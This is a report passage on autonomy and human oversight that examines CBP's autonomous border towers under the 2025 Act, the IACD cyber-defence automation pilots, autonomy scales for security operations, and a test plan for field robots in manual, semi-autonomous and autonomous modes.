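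The expansion will probably cost more than the $1 billion that EFF and others reported. GAO's figure of about $1 billion is what the programme expects to receive from the 2025 Act, for new towers and for upgrades to old ones. Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* reports that CBP gave Anduril the contract in December 2025 for more than 200 towers, or up to $1.8 million each. At that price, 1,497 towers would cost about $2.7 billion, though other models may be cheaper. CBP officials also told GAO that they already need more money than planned to maintain the towers.

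In November 2021, CBP set three key performance goals for the programme: detection, availability and data transmission. The existing towers have met all three, but CBP has not begun testing for future deployments. None of the goals covers how many people must monitor a tower or whether anyone reaches the person it detects.

### The definition, clause by clause

Section 90004 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on 4 July 2025, gives CBP $6.168 billion to spend by September 2029. The text reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) lists eight purposes, from drug-scanning equipment to the commemoration of border-security events, but does not state how much should go to towers. The report in Government Technology (2026) that the Act directed $6 billion toward AI-integrated towers is therefore an overstatement.

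The definition of "autonomous" in subsection (c) begins with a system designed to apply "artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or other algorithms". The last item makes the others redundant. A program that compares two video frames and flags any patch that has moved is an algorithm, so the list excludes almost nothing that runs on a computer. This wording does not require AI in every tower, although news reports have said that the law does.

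The next clause is more demanding. It requires the system to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest in real time", so the system must do all four tasks. The Act doesn't define them. Plausibly, detecting means registering that something is there, classifying means sorting it as a person, vehicle or animal, and tracking means following the same target as it moves. "Identify" is less clear, since it could mean recognising a particular individual. Mike Wagner, a GDIT vice-president, uses "identification" for finer sorting, where the software distinguishes a person with a long rifle from a person with a backpack. In that sense, "identify" overlaps with "classify".

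The definition doesn't set a number for "accurately." A tower that mistakes one person in a hundred for a cow and one that mistakes one in three might both qualify, depending on where CBP sets the threshold. Santana notes that experts have warned of potential bias in AI decision-making at the border. The definition offers little protection against this, because a tower could be accurate on average but do badly in one kind of terrain, or with people who crawl. Wagner's answer is to train the software on what agents have seen in each environment over the past 10 or 20 years. That should reduce errors in familiar situations, but the software may still struggle with people who change how they cross.

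These four tasks must allow the system to make "operational adjustments", another term the Act leaves undefined. The obvious example is a camera that turns and zooms to follow a walker detected by the radar. The clause does not require the tower to send a patrol or choose between two alarms. Because the definition uses the word "can", a tower that is able to operate this way would meet it even if an agent steered the camera by hand all night.

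The last clause requires the system to make its adjustments "without the active engagement of personnel or continuous human command or control". In ordinary English, "without A or B" means with neither. A lawyer might argue that the "or" offers alternatives, so that the absence of continuous control is enough. A tower might scan on its own but wait for an agent to press a button before its camera follows anything it finds. This tower is plainly semi-autonomous, yet it would satisfy the clause on the lawyer's reading because nobody controls it continuously. It fails on the ordinary reading because the agent is actively engaged in every adjustment.

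Some semi-autonomous towers meet the Act's definition even on the ordinary reading. Suppose a tower follows walkers unaided but refers the image to an agent when it cannot distinguish a person from a calf. It makes its adjustments alone, which is all that the last clause requires, even though its work includes a planned human step. This tower would be semi-autonomous under the four-grade scheme, because it needs help to finish classifying what it sees, and probably under NIST's definitions too. But the Act has no intermediate category. Only autonomous towers are eligible for the money, so manufacturers and CBP have a reason to read the definition broadly.

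### Who passed the test

Under subsection (b), CBP may not use the section's funds to buy or deploy towers on the southwest and northern borders unless it has "tested and accepted" them as delivering autonomous capabilities. CBP therefore evaluates the towers it buys, and the Act does not specify a test, a passing standard or an outside evaluator.

The condition restricts only money from this section, though most accounts describe it more broadly. Santana, for example, writes that the law requires CBP to buy only autonomous towers. The condition also omits the maritime border, although the same section pays for surveillance technology there. GAO reports that the 1,497 new towers are for "coastal and maritime domains", so the condition may not apply to many of them, but CBP intends them to be autonomous anyway.

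A CBP spokesperson confirmed to The Intercept in July 2025 that only Anduril qualified at first. The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* argued that the definition reads like a description of the company's product. Dave Maass of EFF said the language appeared to grant Anduril "an exclusive license". Elbit and General Dynamics, which had built many of the older towers, could not sell new ones under this funding until CBP accepted their technology. The Intercept also cited GAO's 2024 finding that the tower programme had failed to address all six of its main privacy protections. These protections matter because some towers stand in residential areas, where most of the people they detect are residents.

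Approval is no longer limited to one vendor. In April 2026 Rodney Scott, the CBP commissioner, told lawmakers that four vendors had passed what he called the "autonomy test", and that a second round would follow in a month or two. FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* reports that outside validators and agents take part in the testing, which partly answers the objection that CBP is evaluating its own purchases. The concern about competition remains, because Anduril won its $363 million contract only five months after the law passed. FedScoop also notes that the department's chief information officer used to work for Anduril.

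The other companies, GDIT, Elbit and Advanced Technology Systems Company, also have contracts, which CBP awarded in September 2023. These are worth up to a combined $1.8 billion over 14 years, but the initial orders totaled only $67.8 million, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Plans To Spend $1.8 Billion On New Border Surveillance Towers*.

By June 2026 CBP had deployed more than 350 of Anduril's standard towers. Anduril had also delivered over 40 of the extended-range model and was building more than 15 a month. The department planned to add AI to 148 older towers in 2026. In its 2027 budget proposal, the White House requested $96.6 million to support 890 autonomous towers, 95 of them new. If CBP reaches 890 in 2027, its autonomous towers alone will outnumber the towers of all kinds that GAO counted.

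### An autonomous tower in a human operation

The definition covers what happens up to the alert. Grading the four functions separately shows how much of the work lies beyond that point.

| Function | Older camera tower | Tower that meets the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | An agent or specialist directs the cameras | The tower scans and points its own cameras |
| Analysing it | An agent or specialist watches the video and judges what it shows | Software distinguishes people, vehicles and animals, and tracks them |
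| Deciding what to do | Agents decide whether to respond | Software determines whether to send an alert; agents decide whether to respond |
| Acting | Agents travel to the place and make the interception | Agents travel to the place and make the interception |

Whether the right-hand column counts as autonomous depends on the task. A good tower may report people crossing a stretch of desert without anyone's help, but intercepting them, or rescuing someone who has collapsed, still takes people. The Act's wording supports the narrower claim that the tower is autonomous at reporting, because it defines "autonomous" only "with respect to capabilities" and does not mention a response. The label therefore does not imply that the border, or even one sector of it, runs by itself.

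The table also shows that agents are in the loop for every interception, because an agent has to go and make it, but out of the loop whenever the software discards a sighting. If the software classifies a group of people as cattle, it sends no alert, so no agent gets to decide whether to respond.

CBP's case for the towers concerns the first two functions. A 2022 document quoted in The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol AI Is Always Watching* (2024) argued that buying technology without AI would require more people to monitor it around the clock, and that autonomous systems should require fewer. Supporters add that agents can then work in the field instead of watching screens. Scott told Congress that the combination of wall and technology "maximizes the use of our most valuable resource, which is our agents".

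CBP is short of people to watch its cameras. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), a study of the northern border, found that specialists there still observe video feeds from camera towers and that CBP has trouble filling the post. Applicants face long background checks, expensive places to live and few chances of promotion, according to Government Executive (2026), which quotes GAO's conclusion that the Border Patrol lacks the resources to monitor its land-based technology fully. These findings support CBP's argument for software that watches the feeds. CBP said in 2022 that it expected the software to reduce the number of staff, but the findings do not show that it has.

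The towers may save agents time on watching, but they also don't add agents to respond. Axios notes that many of the new towers stand where there are few agents, which makes sense for surveillance but makes it hard to get help to somebody quickly. A 2020 study by the research organisation RAND, summarised by Washington Technology, found that some tower locations hindered apprehensions because people made detours to avoid them. A 2025 study in the journal *Political Geography* found that such detours doubled the water that walkers lost. Neither study examined AI-enabled towers. Longer-range models might leave fewer ways round, or they might push the detours further into the desert.

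### Deaths within range

Journalists have provided the best evidence on how the whole chain performs. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) opens with the case of José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico on 8 April 2024 within range of three towers. His crossing should have set off "a chain of technological alerts and human responses". Instead, landfill workers were the first to spot him. He later died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower.

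Their investigation for MIT Technology Review compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains had turned up with the positions of nearly 600 towers. *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026) reports that more than 1,050 people died within the towers' advertised range between 2015 and early 2026, including over 110 near Anduril's autonomous towers since 2021. Most of the deaths occurred outside blind spots.

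These numbers are not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people the same towers detected in time, and someone can die within range after a tower has sent its alert. The total may also be too low. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) calls it an undercount because CBP publishes no full map of its towers, and adds that the journalists' installation dates were inexact.

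The investigation found failures at different points in the chain from detection to response. Some towers were broken, so they collected no information. The headline of Tuccille's *One-Third of Expensive Border Surveillance Towers Don't Work* (2024), published in the magazine Reason in October, had already put the share at a third. CBP officials told GAO that the older towers have worked more of the time since February 2025, thanks to spare parts and new equipment. Other towers were working but failed to capture a crossing, or the software misclassified groups of people as cattle. In other cases, the tower sent an alert but agents were too busy to respond. Better software would reduce the misclassifications, but it wouldn't help when agents can't respond to an alert, and extra alerts could make that problem worse.

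CBP replied that it evaluates the technology on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. This list is much broader than the programme's three performance goals, and it is the right one for judging an operation. Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers once it has them, and that a death nearby does not mean a tower missed a detection. Both points are fair, but they make it hard to assign responsibility for any particular death, because Anduril is responsible for the tower and CBP for the response, and an outsider cannot tell which failed. Comparing the towers' alert records with each death would often show which. CBP does not formally investigate whether its surveillance should have detected the people who died, and sources told the journalists that it has never audited the deaths near its towers, although it has been able to since at least 2015.

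## Cyber defence: from connected tools to responses approved in advance

When a border tower sends an alert, agents travel to the site. In a computer network, the equipment that detects a threat can often respond to it as well. A firewall, which filters traffic between a network and the internet, can report a suspicious connection and block it a moment later. Nobody has to travel, so the main delay is often the wait for a person to approve the response.

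The people who approve a response work in a security operations centre, the cyber equivalent of a guard's control room, and have more alerts than they can read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which such teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

In 2014 the US Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency began Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), a project to automate part of this work. They developed it with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a not-for-profit research laboratory. IACD is a framework that an organisation applies to the security tools it already owns.

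### From sensing to acting

The project's reference architecture, IACD (2016), divides a response into four steps. Suppose that somebody at a bank downloads a suspicious file:

1. **Sensing.** Security software on the computer reports the file. Following the bank's rules, the system either logs the event or passes it on as an alert.
2. **Sense-making.** The system searches for earlier sightings of the same file, and may send it to a service that opens it in isolation to see what it does.
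3. **Decision-making.** The system selects a response, such as quarantining the computer. If the bank's policy requires it, a person takes part in this decision.
4. **Acting.** The system translates the response into commands for particular devices, which carry them out.

These steps closely match the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. IACD's designers also wanted each organisation to be able to raise or lower its level of automation. The bank could leave the first two steps to software and every decision to its analysts, then automate some decisions as it came to trust the system.

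As in the warehouse, an automatic response depends on integration. CyberScoop's *Looking to fit it all together, banks adopt standards for cyber automation* quotes a comparison with plumbing, where universal standards ensure that a new part fits the pipes at home. APL eventually connected more than 50 commercial products and services in this way. Vendors supplied more of the connectors over time, but the sense-making and decision-making parts were custom-built in each of the first five rounds of development. Although standard connections let the tools exchange messages, somebody still had to work out how each organisation should respond to them.

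Connecting the tools also creates a risk. IACD's designers recognised that an intruder who gained control of the system could make it block legitimate work. They planned "trust services" to protect the system, but did not exercise them in any of those five rounds.

### Playbooks

A playbook sets out an organisation's procedure for a type of incident. *Automating the Defense* (Vermilye, 2017) distinguishes it from two more specific versions of the procedure. The playbook is written for people and does not specify which steps a machine will perform. A workflow turns the playbook into technical steps, with options for human input. A local version adapts the workflow to one organisation's equipment and policies.

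For example, a playbook might require staff to check whether anyone in the organisation uses a suspect internet address before blocking it. One workflow could have the software search the logs and then wait for an analyst, while another could let it block the address immediately. Both workflows follow the same playbook, but at different grades. IACD's *Shareable Automation and Orchestration Workflows* (2020) offers several versions of many workflows, for organisations with different attitudes to risk.

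Vermilye recommends starting with repetitive tasks, such as searching logs and gathering background on a threat, then moving on to actions somebody has already authorised. Vermilye thinks going straight to full automation is "probably a mistake", so early workflows should include human checks that the organisation can automate later.

Playbooks change what the analysts do. IACD's summary of the project describes moving people out of the response loop and into planning and approving responses "on the loop". For instance, when another organisation shares a new response, a person checks whether it would harm the receiving organisation's work and approves or rejects it. The system can choose only from approved responses.

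This use of "on the loop" is looser than usual, because someone who approved a playbook in March isn't necessarily watching when it runs in June. If nobody is watching, people are out of the loop for that action. The approval counts as setup, like the no-go zones on the vacuum cleaner's map. A response that follows a fixed rule is still automation.

Approving a playbook is also a bigger decision than approving one action, because any mistake in it will recur. Parkes (2018), in *Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense Operationalization Lessons Learned*, advises organisations to consider what would happen if a workflow ran 2,000 times a day instead of 20, and how they would return to the manual process.

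### Three hours in a queue

APL tested the approach with three financial institutions and FS-ISAC, an organisation through which financial firms share information about threats. *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) reports that the team began by observing and interviewing staff in October 2017 and ran the pilot from April to September 2018.

The pilot dealt with indicators of compromise, which are evidence of a possible attack, such as an internet address or a file that attackers have used. Software at FS-ISAC scored and published each indicator without human involvement. Workflows varied between institutions. In a typical one, software checked an address against the institution's lists of trusted and blocked addresses, looked up its reputation, and searched the last 30 days of logs for connections to it. It then summarised the results in a ticket. An analyst reviewed the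 ticket and chose a response, which the software carried out.

| Stage, average per indicator | Manual process | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Score and publish the indicator | 5 hours 49 minutes | 1 minute |
| Start the response | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Complete the response and close the ticket | 10 minutes | 3 hours 3 minutes |
| Total | 9 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

The last stage took much longer than before, because each indicator waited about three hours for an analyst's approval. Without that wait, the whole process would have taken about seven minutes.

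Almost six of the nearly seven hours the pilot saved per indicator came from FS-ISAC's scoring, which had no human step. At the institutions, where analysts still approved responses, the time fell only from 4 hours 10 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes. The delay probably came from tickets waiting for a free analyst rather than from slow decisions, since analysts completed a response in ten minutes in the manual process.

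Frick does not report how many proposed blocks the analysts refused, so we cannot tell whether the three-hour wait prevented any mistakes. This is a serious gap, because the approval step exists to prevent mistakes.

In July 2020, Johns Hopkins APL reported larger improvements from its earlier work. It said response times had dropped from 11 hours to 10 minutes, and some preapproved responses took one second. APL did not say which pilot produced these figures, and they don't match Frick's table. But the one-second responses fit Frick's finding that most of the remaining delay was the wait for approval.

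A second pilot applied the method to government networks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, funded it in 2019, according to its *State, Local, Tribal & Territorial Indicators of Compromise Automation Pilot Fact Sheet*. Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas and Maricopa County took part, along with the organisation through which state and local governments share threat information. Software scored the indicators and sent them to the participants, who could block them automatically. Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that defence time fell from about three days to less than three minutes.

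APL also reports that one state blocked 270,000 attacks on the day their source first appeared, and half a million over several days. The first figure seems to come from a single source. If so, it measures how often one attacker tried rather than how many different threats the state stopped. APL does not report how many legitimate connections the participants blocked by mistake. The three-minute figure is better evidence than these counts, although it measures speed rather than accuracy. StateScoop adds that usually only larger, more mature security teams have such tools, so smaller governments may struggle to repeat the result.

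### Benefit against regret

APL looked for responses that could safely go ahead without waiting for approval. In *Low-Regret Response Actions*, Watson and Hancock (2018) argue that organisations should focus on when to automate an action instead of which actions to automate, because an action that is harmless on one occasion can do damage on another. APL also found that many organisations insist on reviewing their own responses but let an antivirus company take the same actions for them, without knowing how the company makes its decisions.

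Johns Hopkins APL's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) sorts responses by their benefit and the regret they might cause. The table gives APL's advice for each combination. APL gives no example for the bottom right cell, so the one shown was added for this report.

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefit** | Remove confirmed malware, or lock an account after repeated failed logins. Most organisations already automate this. | Patch a vital system. Keep human oversight, and rely more on prevention. |
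| **Low benefit** | Block a suspect address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted. This is the best place to add automation. | Disconnect a vital system because of an unconfirmed suspicion. Investigate first, and do not automate. |

*Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) defines an action as low-regret if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations, whether or not the threat is real. An organisation can therefore assess regret by checking its logs for what it uses, without first establishing what the attacker intends, which may take hours.

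A simple calculation shows why this helps. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *b* the net benefit of acting at once if it is, and *r* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting at once is better than doing nothing if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *r*, which means that:

p > r / (b + r)

Suppose that blocking the suspect address is worth £1,000 if it is malicious and costs £1 if it isn't, because nobody in the organisation uses it. Blocking is then worthwhile if the probability of a real threat is above 0.1%, so there is little point in investigating. If the logs show that the sales team connects to the address every day, *r* is much larger and the case should go to an analyst.

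Suppose the software suspects an intruder on the server that processes a company's orders. Disconnecting the server would save £200,000 if the suspicion is right, but would cost £50,000 in lost orders if it is wrong. The threshold is now 20%, and somebody has to check whether the evidence is that strong. These sums are invented and APL's matrix doesn't use numbers, but they show why the first response can run without approval and the second usually can't.

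The calculation also shows a weakness in the matrix. APL treats unconfirmed threats as low-benefit, so its benefit rating combines the probability that a threat is real with the damage it would do. A slight suspicion of a disastrous intrusion could end up in the same cell as a strong suspicion of a trivial one, although the two need different responses.

Frick found that up to 99% of the indicators that were not false positives could meet the low-regret test, because nobody in the receiving organisation had used the address, site or file. In that best case, only 10 of every 1,000 would need further checks, and software could resolve some of those too. This also limits the benefit, since blocking an address nobody was going to contact prevents nothing. Automation still makes sense because each block takes so little effort that a few useful ones can justify the rest.

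The test is also limited because the logs cover only past use. If the company signs a contract with a new supplier next week, an old block may disrupt work with that supplier. Frick therefore recommends workflows that make it easy to undo a block.

The description of "low regret" in APL's news release about the state pilot includes confidence that the indicator is malicious, which Frick's definition does not require. A reader of the release could therefore expect stronger evidence behind each block than the method provides.

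### Two scales for security work

The benefit and regret test helps an organisation decide about one action at a time. Researchers have also proposed general scales. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) uses three steps: assisted, augmented and fully autonomous. Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels for security operations centres, adapted from the SAE scale for cars. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) also has five levels, for building, defending and testing software.

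| Level | Mohsin and colleagues | Ghanem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything by hand | A person acts; the machine may supply information |
| 1 | AI ranks alerts and recommends actions; analysts decide | The machine proposes; a person decides and acts |
| 2 | Software prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions | The machine acts after a person approves that action |
| 3 | AI performs defined tasks alone; analysts supervise and handle exceptions | The machine acts within limits set in advance; a person can veto or halt it, and checks a sample afterwards |
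| 4 | AI runs most operations; analysts audit it and set policy | The machine acts; people hear about it afterwards or not at all |

The levels are similar, but Mohsin and colleagues are unclear about the human's role. Their heading for Level 3 includes "Human-in-the-Loop", but the text describes analysts as on the loop. Elsewhere they class Level 2 as on the loop, although critical actions at that level need approval first.

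They also offer a formula for the appropriate amount of autonomy, *A*:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

*C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1. The two λs are weights. Human involvement is 1 − *A*. The formula reflects the reasonable idea that people should delegate less when a task is complex or risky and more when they have grounds for trust.

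However, it gives trust too much influence. Suppose the weights are 0.5 each and trust is 0.8. For disconnecting the order server, with a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 0.9, *A* is 0.85. This falls between the ranges for Level 3 (0.7 to 0.8) and Level 4 (0.9 to 1.0), so the task has no level. It is also far above the range for Level 2 (0.4 to 0.6), where Mohsin and colleagues place the isolation of critical servers. With these weights and this much trust, no task can score below 0.8, however dangerous. At full trust, every task scores 1. A system that has earned trust by blocking thousands of addresses should not therefore be free to disconnect the company's servers.

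### Approving each action or setting limits in advance

Ghanem regards the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 as the critical one. At Level 2, a person approves each action, while at Level 3, a person decides beforehand what the machine may do alone, which Ghanem calls the "action envelope", and then supervises. Ghanem attributes most disputes about "human oversight" to confusion over which side of this boundary people mean. Users of general AI agents face a similar choice between approving each action and setting limits in advance when they choose their permission settings.

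Five criteria determine the highest level for each type of action:

- **Consequence:** how much harm a mistaken action would do.
- **Reversibility:** whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
- **Time-criticality:** whether the decision has to come before a competent person could review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether a check that is independent of the machine can establish that the action is right.
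- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker could influence the information on which the machine acts.

Level 4 requires that an action have minor consequences, be reversible and verifiable, and involve low exposure. Sorting and ranking alerts can qualify because it changes nothing on the network. Level 3 is for actions that fail one of these conditions, and for urgent actions that are either reversible or verifiable. Level 2 is for actions that are harmful if mistaken or hard to undo, provided there is time for a proper review. If nobody can verify the machine's judgement and either the stakes or the exposure is high, the machine may only advise.

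The two earlier examples show how this works. The ratings below are an illustration, but the maximum levels are Ghanem's.

| Criterion | Blocking one address | Disconnecting the order server |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low, if nobody uses the address | High, because orders stop |
| Reversibility | High, if the block expires automatically | High only if automatic restoration exists and staff have tested it |
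| Time-criticality | High during an attack | High if data is leaving the company |
| Verifiability | High for regret, because the logs show who uses the address | Lower, because it takes an investigation to confirm an intruder |
| Adversarial exposure | Some, because the indicator comes from outside | Some, because an intruder may have altered the evidence |
| Maximum level | 3 | 3 with tested restoration, otherwise 2 |

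The server's level depends on whether the company can reconnect it quickly, and a better detection model would not change that. A company that wants faster responses might therefore do better to spend its money on testing restoration than on improving detection.

The rule leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low", so two companies could follow it and assign different levels to the same action. Ghanem also defines time-criticality as the time available divided by the time a reviewer needs, so urgent decisions score low, although the rule treats them as high. Simply inverting the ratio would fix this. The hardest case is an urgent action that nobody can undo or verify. Ghanem would not let the machine take it, which may be right, but this leaves the company exposed until an analyst arrives.

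At Ghanem's Level 3, a supervisor can veto an action in real time, but this is unrealistic when a response takes one second. The supervisor can only reverse the block or stop later ones, so people are effectively out of the loop for the individual action. The safeguards that matter are the limits set beforehand and the ability to undo the action.

People who must approve every action tend to stop checking after a long series of correct proposals. Ghanem therefore asks reviewers at Level 2 to record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, which would make approval more meaningful but slower. Ghanem also predicts that, at high volumes, checking a sample of actions taken within limits will catch more errors than approving each one, but the article reports no new experiment. Frick's pilots offer partial support, since the organisations found it more efficient to review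 how the automation performed than to review each indicator, though this finding concerns efficiency rather than the number of errors caught.

Frick and Ghanem disagree about how to widen the limits. After the financial pilot, Frick advised organisations to build automation that lets them easily remove human steps "as comfort increases". Comfort is a poor guide if people grow comfortable because they have stopped checking. Ghanem instead requires a named person to approve and record each change to the limits. This rule is better, though requiring that person to look at the error rate first would improve it.

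### Are the products autonomous?

In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the roboticist Mayoral-Vilches argues that security companies call automated or semi-autonomous products "autonomous". The paper uses the uncertainty test to distinguish automation from autonomy. Customers who believe the label may reduce their oversight when they most need it.

The main example is XBOW, an AI system that tests software for security flaws. It reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that rewards people who report such flaws. Its makers called it "fully autonomous" and said that it needed no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches is right that XBOW was semi-autonomous in the whole task of finding and reporting flaws. However, the makers explained that they reviewed the findings to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, so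 people may have given more help than the system needed. "Autonomous" may have been fair if the task was only to find flaws.

Mayoral-Vilches also has a commercial interest, as an employee of Alias Robotics and a co-developer of CAI, a system of the same general kind as XBOW. The paper places CAI at Level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, the highest level that it says any existing system has approached. Yet it also describes CAI as semi-autonomous in practice, with a human supervisor, and argues that required human approvals limit a system to Level 3. This makes it hard to see why CAI should rank above its competitors. The distinction between automation and autonomy is still sound, but customers shouldn't rely on the paper to rank products.

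The paper dates from June 2025, and part of it was soon out of date. That August, the US defence research agency DARPA announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which systems had to find and repair software flaws without human involvement. Ghanem reports that the finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and produced acceptable repairs for 68% of those. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and repaired 11 of them. Under the four-grade scheme, these systems were autonomous for that task, even though they missed some flaws. They did not reach Mayoral-Vilches's Level 5, which requires a system to handle every security task in all conditions, a standard no human team could meet either.

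"Semi-autonomous" was still a common everyday description in late 2026. In September, the Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, described financial firms' operations as "going semi-autonomous", with AI moving from recommending actions to taking them in fraud prevention, security operations centres and other areas. This fits Mayoral-Vilches's account of how organisations use such products, but it doesn't show that the products are incapable of more autonomy. Under Ghanem's criteria, a bank that had never tested how to restore a server would still need a person to approve disconnecting it, however capable its software was.

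## Testing a field robot in manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes

A company that has tested how to restore its order server can let software disconnect the server without waiting for approval. Testing matters even more for robots that work outdoors. The robot has to do each job the operator gives up, and somebody has to check that it can, so choosing a grade of control sets engineering requirements.

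The 2019 test plan by Norris and Patterson is an example of such a list. It covers field robots, which are mobile machines for open, unpredictable ground. They range from slightly larger than a small lawnmower to the size of a farm tractor, and may weed crops, fight fires or search for survivors. The plan has three control modes: manual, semi-autonomous or tele-operated (which it treats as one), and autonomous. Norris developed the tests while working in the robotics industry and tried them on several proprietary robots. The tutorial shows how engineers specify tests but doesn't report how those robots performed.

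### What the robot must do in each mode

Before testing starts, the robot's builders, buyers and other stakeholders agree on a table of behaviours and modes. They mark a combination as "required" if the robot must pass a test of it, or as a "goal" if the behaviour is only desirable. A blank means that they will not test it. Norris and Patterson give this example:

| Behaviour | Manual | Semi-autonomous or tele-operated | Autonomous |
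|---|---|---|---|
| Basic navigation | Required | Required | Goal |
| Route planning | – | Goal | Goal |
| Communicate status | Required | Required | Required |
| Observe and report conditions near the vehicle | – | Goal | Required |
| Detect and evaluate terrain features | – | – | Required |
| Detect and report people nearby | Goal | – | Goal |
| Search an area | – | Required | Goal |
| Avoid specified areas | Required | Required | Required |
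| Avoid fixed and moving obstacles | – | Goal | Required |

The robot has to detect terrain features only in autonomous mode. In manual mode, a driver who sees soft mud ahead can steer around it, so the robot doesn't need to detect it. Without a driver, the robot needs sensors and software that can distinguish mud from firm ground, and a test to show that they work. For the same reason, obstacle avoidance has no entry for manual mode, but is a goal in semi-autonomous mode and a requirement in autonomous mode.

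Other entries are harder to explain. In autonomous mode, basic navigation is a goal rather than a requirement, although a robot that cannot navigate can do little else by itself. Detecting people is at most a goal in every mode. The requirement to avoid moving obstacles should protect somebody who walks into the robot's path, but it wouldn't help the robot detect a child playing beside it. Norris and Patterson offer the table only as an illustration, and a buyer should not copy it.

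The tests start on a clear course, the easiest case. Testers then add obstacles, move on to more demanding modes and behaviours, and finally try rougher terrain. If the robot fails because of a design flaw, testing stops and the designers try again.

### Stopping, detecting obstacles and losing the signal

In the stopping test, the robot accelerates along a marked course until somebody stops it by remote control. It might have to stop within 2 metres when travelling at its design speed and within 3 metres at its maximum safe speed, and then keep its brake on. According to Norris and Patterson, manual mode doesn't need this test because an operator with complete control doesn't need a remote kill switch. The operator can brake, but when the robot sets its own speed, the switch may be the only way for a person to stop it.

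However, their step-by-step procedure includes four manual runs. The operator stops the robot with the ordinary controls at each of the two speeds, and then a person escorting the vehicle does the same with the emergency stop. The procedure is safer than the rule because "manual" in this plan includes driving by radio, and another test has the operator drive the robot in manual mode until it goes out of range. A driver who has lost the signal no longer has complete control, so the escort would need a working emergency stop.

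It is also unclear what an emergency stop should do. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary for unmanned systems, defines an emergency stop as an operator's command that removes power from all moving functions and overrides every other control. But an appendix lists questions the working group had not settled, including whether a machine should stop immediately or as safely as possible. Some vehicles need power to brake or steer, so cutting it immediately could make things worse. A drone may be able to use an emergency stop only on the ground.

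For the obstacle-detection test, the robot stands still in autonomous mode while testers place cones, balls, rocks and branches around it. They compare the areas where it detects them with the requirements, and draw its blind spots on a diagram. They repeat this for each type of sensor, because a camera and a laser scanner cover different areas. One evaluation takes about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the stopping test.

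This test shows only whether the robot detects an object. To see whether it reacts sensibly, testers later put fixed obstacles, moving obstacles and holes on the driving courses. Sensors may have trouble detecting holes, so Norris and Patterson recommend using only one hole at a time until the technology improves. This makes the test manageable, but a robot that passes may still fail on a track with potholes every few metres.

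In the communications test, the robot travels away from the antenna until it loses contact. The operator drives it in manual mode and monitors it in autonomous mode. Control should get worse gradually as the signal weakens, a switch between radios should affect only the video, and the robot should stop at maximum range.

A robot that somebody is steering should clearly stop when it loses the signal, but stopping limits what an autonomous robot can do. Huang, Messina and Albus, in *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, report on a 2003 government workshop where participants gave poor communications, for example deep inside tunnels, as a reason to want autonomy. A robot that stops when it loses the signal can't inspect the rest of the tunnel, but if it continues, nobody can stop it remotely. It could also return to base. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*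 (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists automatic return after a loss of communications among the proven capabilities that the armed forces underused. Stakeholders therefore have to choose and test a response to a lost signal for each mission.

### Two modes in one column

A tele-operated robot needs clear video, a short delay and good controls because a person directs it continuously. A semi-autonomous robot needs the same things when a person takes over, but it also has to detect obstacles while it works alone and hand over control safely. These additional needs are easy to miss when a table puts both kinds of robot in the same column.

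The test plan misses most of them. In the communications test and the first three driving courses, the semi-autonomous steps are almost identical to the manual ones. For the semi-autonomous test on the first driving course, Norris and Patterson tell testers to start "tele-operation mode". They list 15 things to measure in manual mode, nearly the same 15 in semi-autonomous mode, and 23 in autonomous mode. The obstacle-detection test runs only in autonomous mode. A semi-autonomous robot could therefore pass every driving test for its mode without driving itself.

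Suppose that a tractor sprays a field alone and calls its operator when a fallen tree blocks the row. A tester would want to know:

- whether the tractor recognises that it needs help, and where it stops
- whether the spray turns off while it waits
- how long the operator takes to understand the situation
- what the tractor does if nobody answers
- whether it resumes in the right row afterwards

The plan has no procedure for any of this. Its robots run in one mode at a time, and a semi-autonomous robot differs most from manual and autonomous ones during the handover.

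The NIST glossary group considered dividing semi-autonomy into operation "by permission" and "by exception". The glossary doesn't define these terms, but they probably correspond to human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop operation. A tester would check that a robot working by permission waits for approval, and that a robot working by exception can receive a veto in time for it to take effect.

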